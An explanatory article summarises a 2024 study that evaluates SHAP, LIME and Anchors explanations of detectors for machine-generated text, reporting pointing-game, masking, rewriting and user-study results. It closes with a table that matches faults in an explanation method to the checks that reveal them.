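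People can usually guess which words matter in a film review, but not which words make a text look machine-written. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested explanations of three detectors on 305 texts written by people or ChatGPT. Its SHAP scores were Owen values computed with the SHAP library's token tree, with mask tokens replacing the removed tokens.

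One check, the pointing game, uses texts made of random human and machine sentences. If the detector classifies such a text as machine-written, the top-scoring token should come from a machine sentence. The table gives the share of texts in which it did.

| Explanation | RoBERTa detector for ChatGPT | RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 | DetectGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
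| Anchors | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Random scores | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

SHAP scored highest on average, but its margin over random scores was small for DetectGPT. The game also assumes that a detector labels a text as machine-written because of its machine-written sentences, and as human-written because of its human-written ones. If a stiff human sentence leads the detector to label the text as machine-written, an explanation that correctly points to that sentence would lose a point.

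SHAP did less well when the researchers masked the ten highest-scoring tokens. On the 105 predictions that were originally wrong, masking the tokens behind the mistake should make the detector more accurate. Accuracy rose by 62 points when they masked the tokens SHAP scored highest and by 75 points when they masked random tokens. On the 810 predictions that were right, accuracy should fall, and it fell by 50 points with SHAP's tokens and 51 with random ones.

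Masking may be a poor test for these detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues note that a detector could treat missing words as a sign in themselves, and that random replacement words made texts look more human. If damaging a text is enough to change the verdict, masking any ten tokens will often change it, and the test would not separate a good ranking from a random one. They also note that such a test may conflict with Shapley values.

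In another of their checks, which used no masks, a language model rewrote the end of each text until the detector's prediction changed, so the new ending must have caused the change. SHAP gave the new ending a higher average score than the unchanged beginning in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for random scores.

Finally, they asked 36 people with a background in computer science to predict the detectors' verdicts on new texts, before and after seeing explanations of similar texts. Accuracy rose from 76% to 78% with SHAP, which could be chance. With LIME it fell from 74% to 64%, although participants rated LIME's explanations as the most useful.

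### Which check detects which fault

| Possible fault | Check | Result that points to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Too few sampled coalitions | Explain the same model again with a new seed | The ranking changes |
| Scores that ignore what the classification layers learned | Give those layers random weights | The top tokens stay nearly the same |
| An explanation that holds for only one training run | Retrain the model and compare | The scores differ by more than they do between repeated runs on one model |
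| Scores that do not identify tokens the output needs | Delete the top tokens, and random ones for comparison | The output changes no sooner than with random deletion |
| A method that misses a cue the model is known to use | Plant a cue and confirm that the model relies on it | The cue ranks low even where the other words contradict it |

The first check should be to repeat the run, because sampling error can look like most of the other faults. This check is uninformative for a deterministic procedure such as SHAP's token tree, which gave identical scores every time for two of the three detectors and would have done so even if the scores were wrong.

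The deletion test needs only a few more model runs, and the random-weights test needs no training. If a deletion test fails, the analyst should repeat it with a different replacement for the hidden tokens, since the masks may be changing the output regardless of which tokens they hide. Retraining and planted cues require new classifiers, so a planted cue tests the explanation method on a model built for the purpose. The method may still miss a subtler cue in the classifier actually in use.
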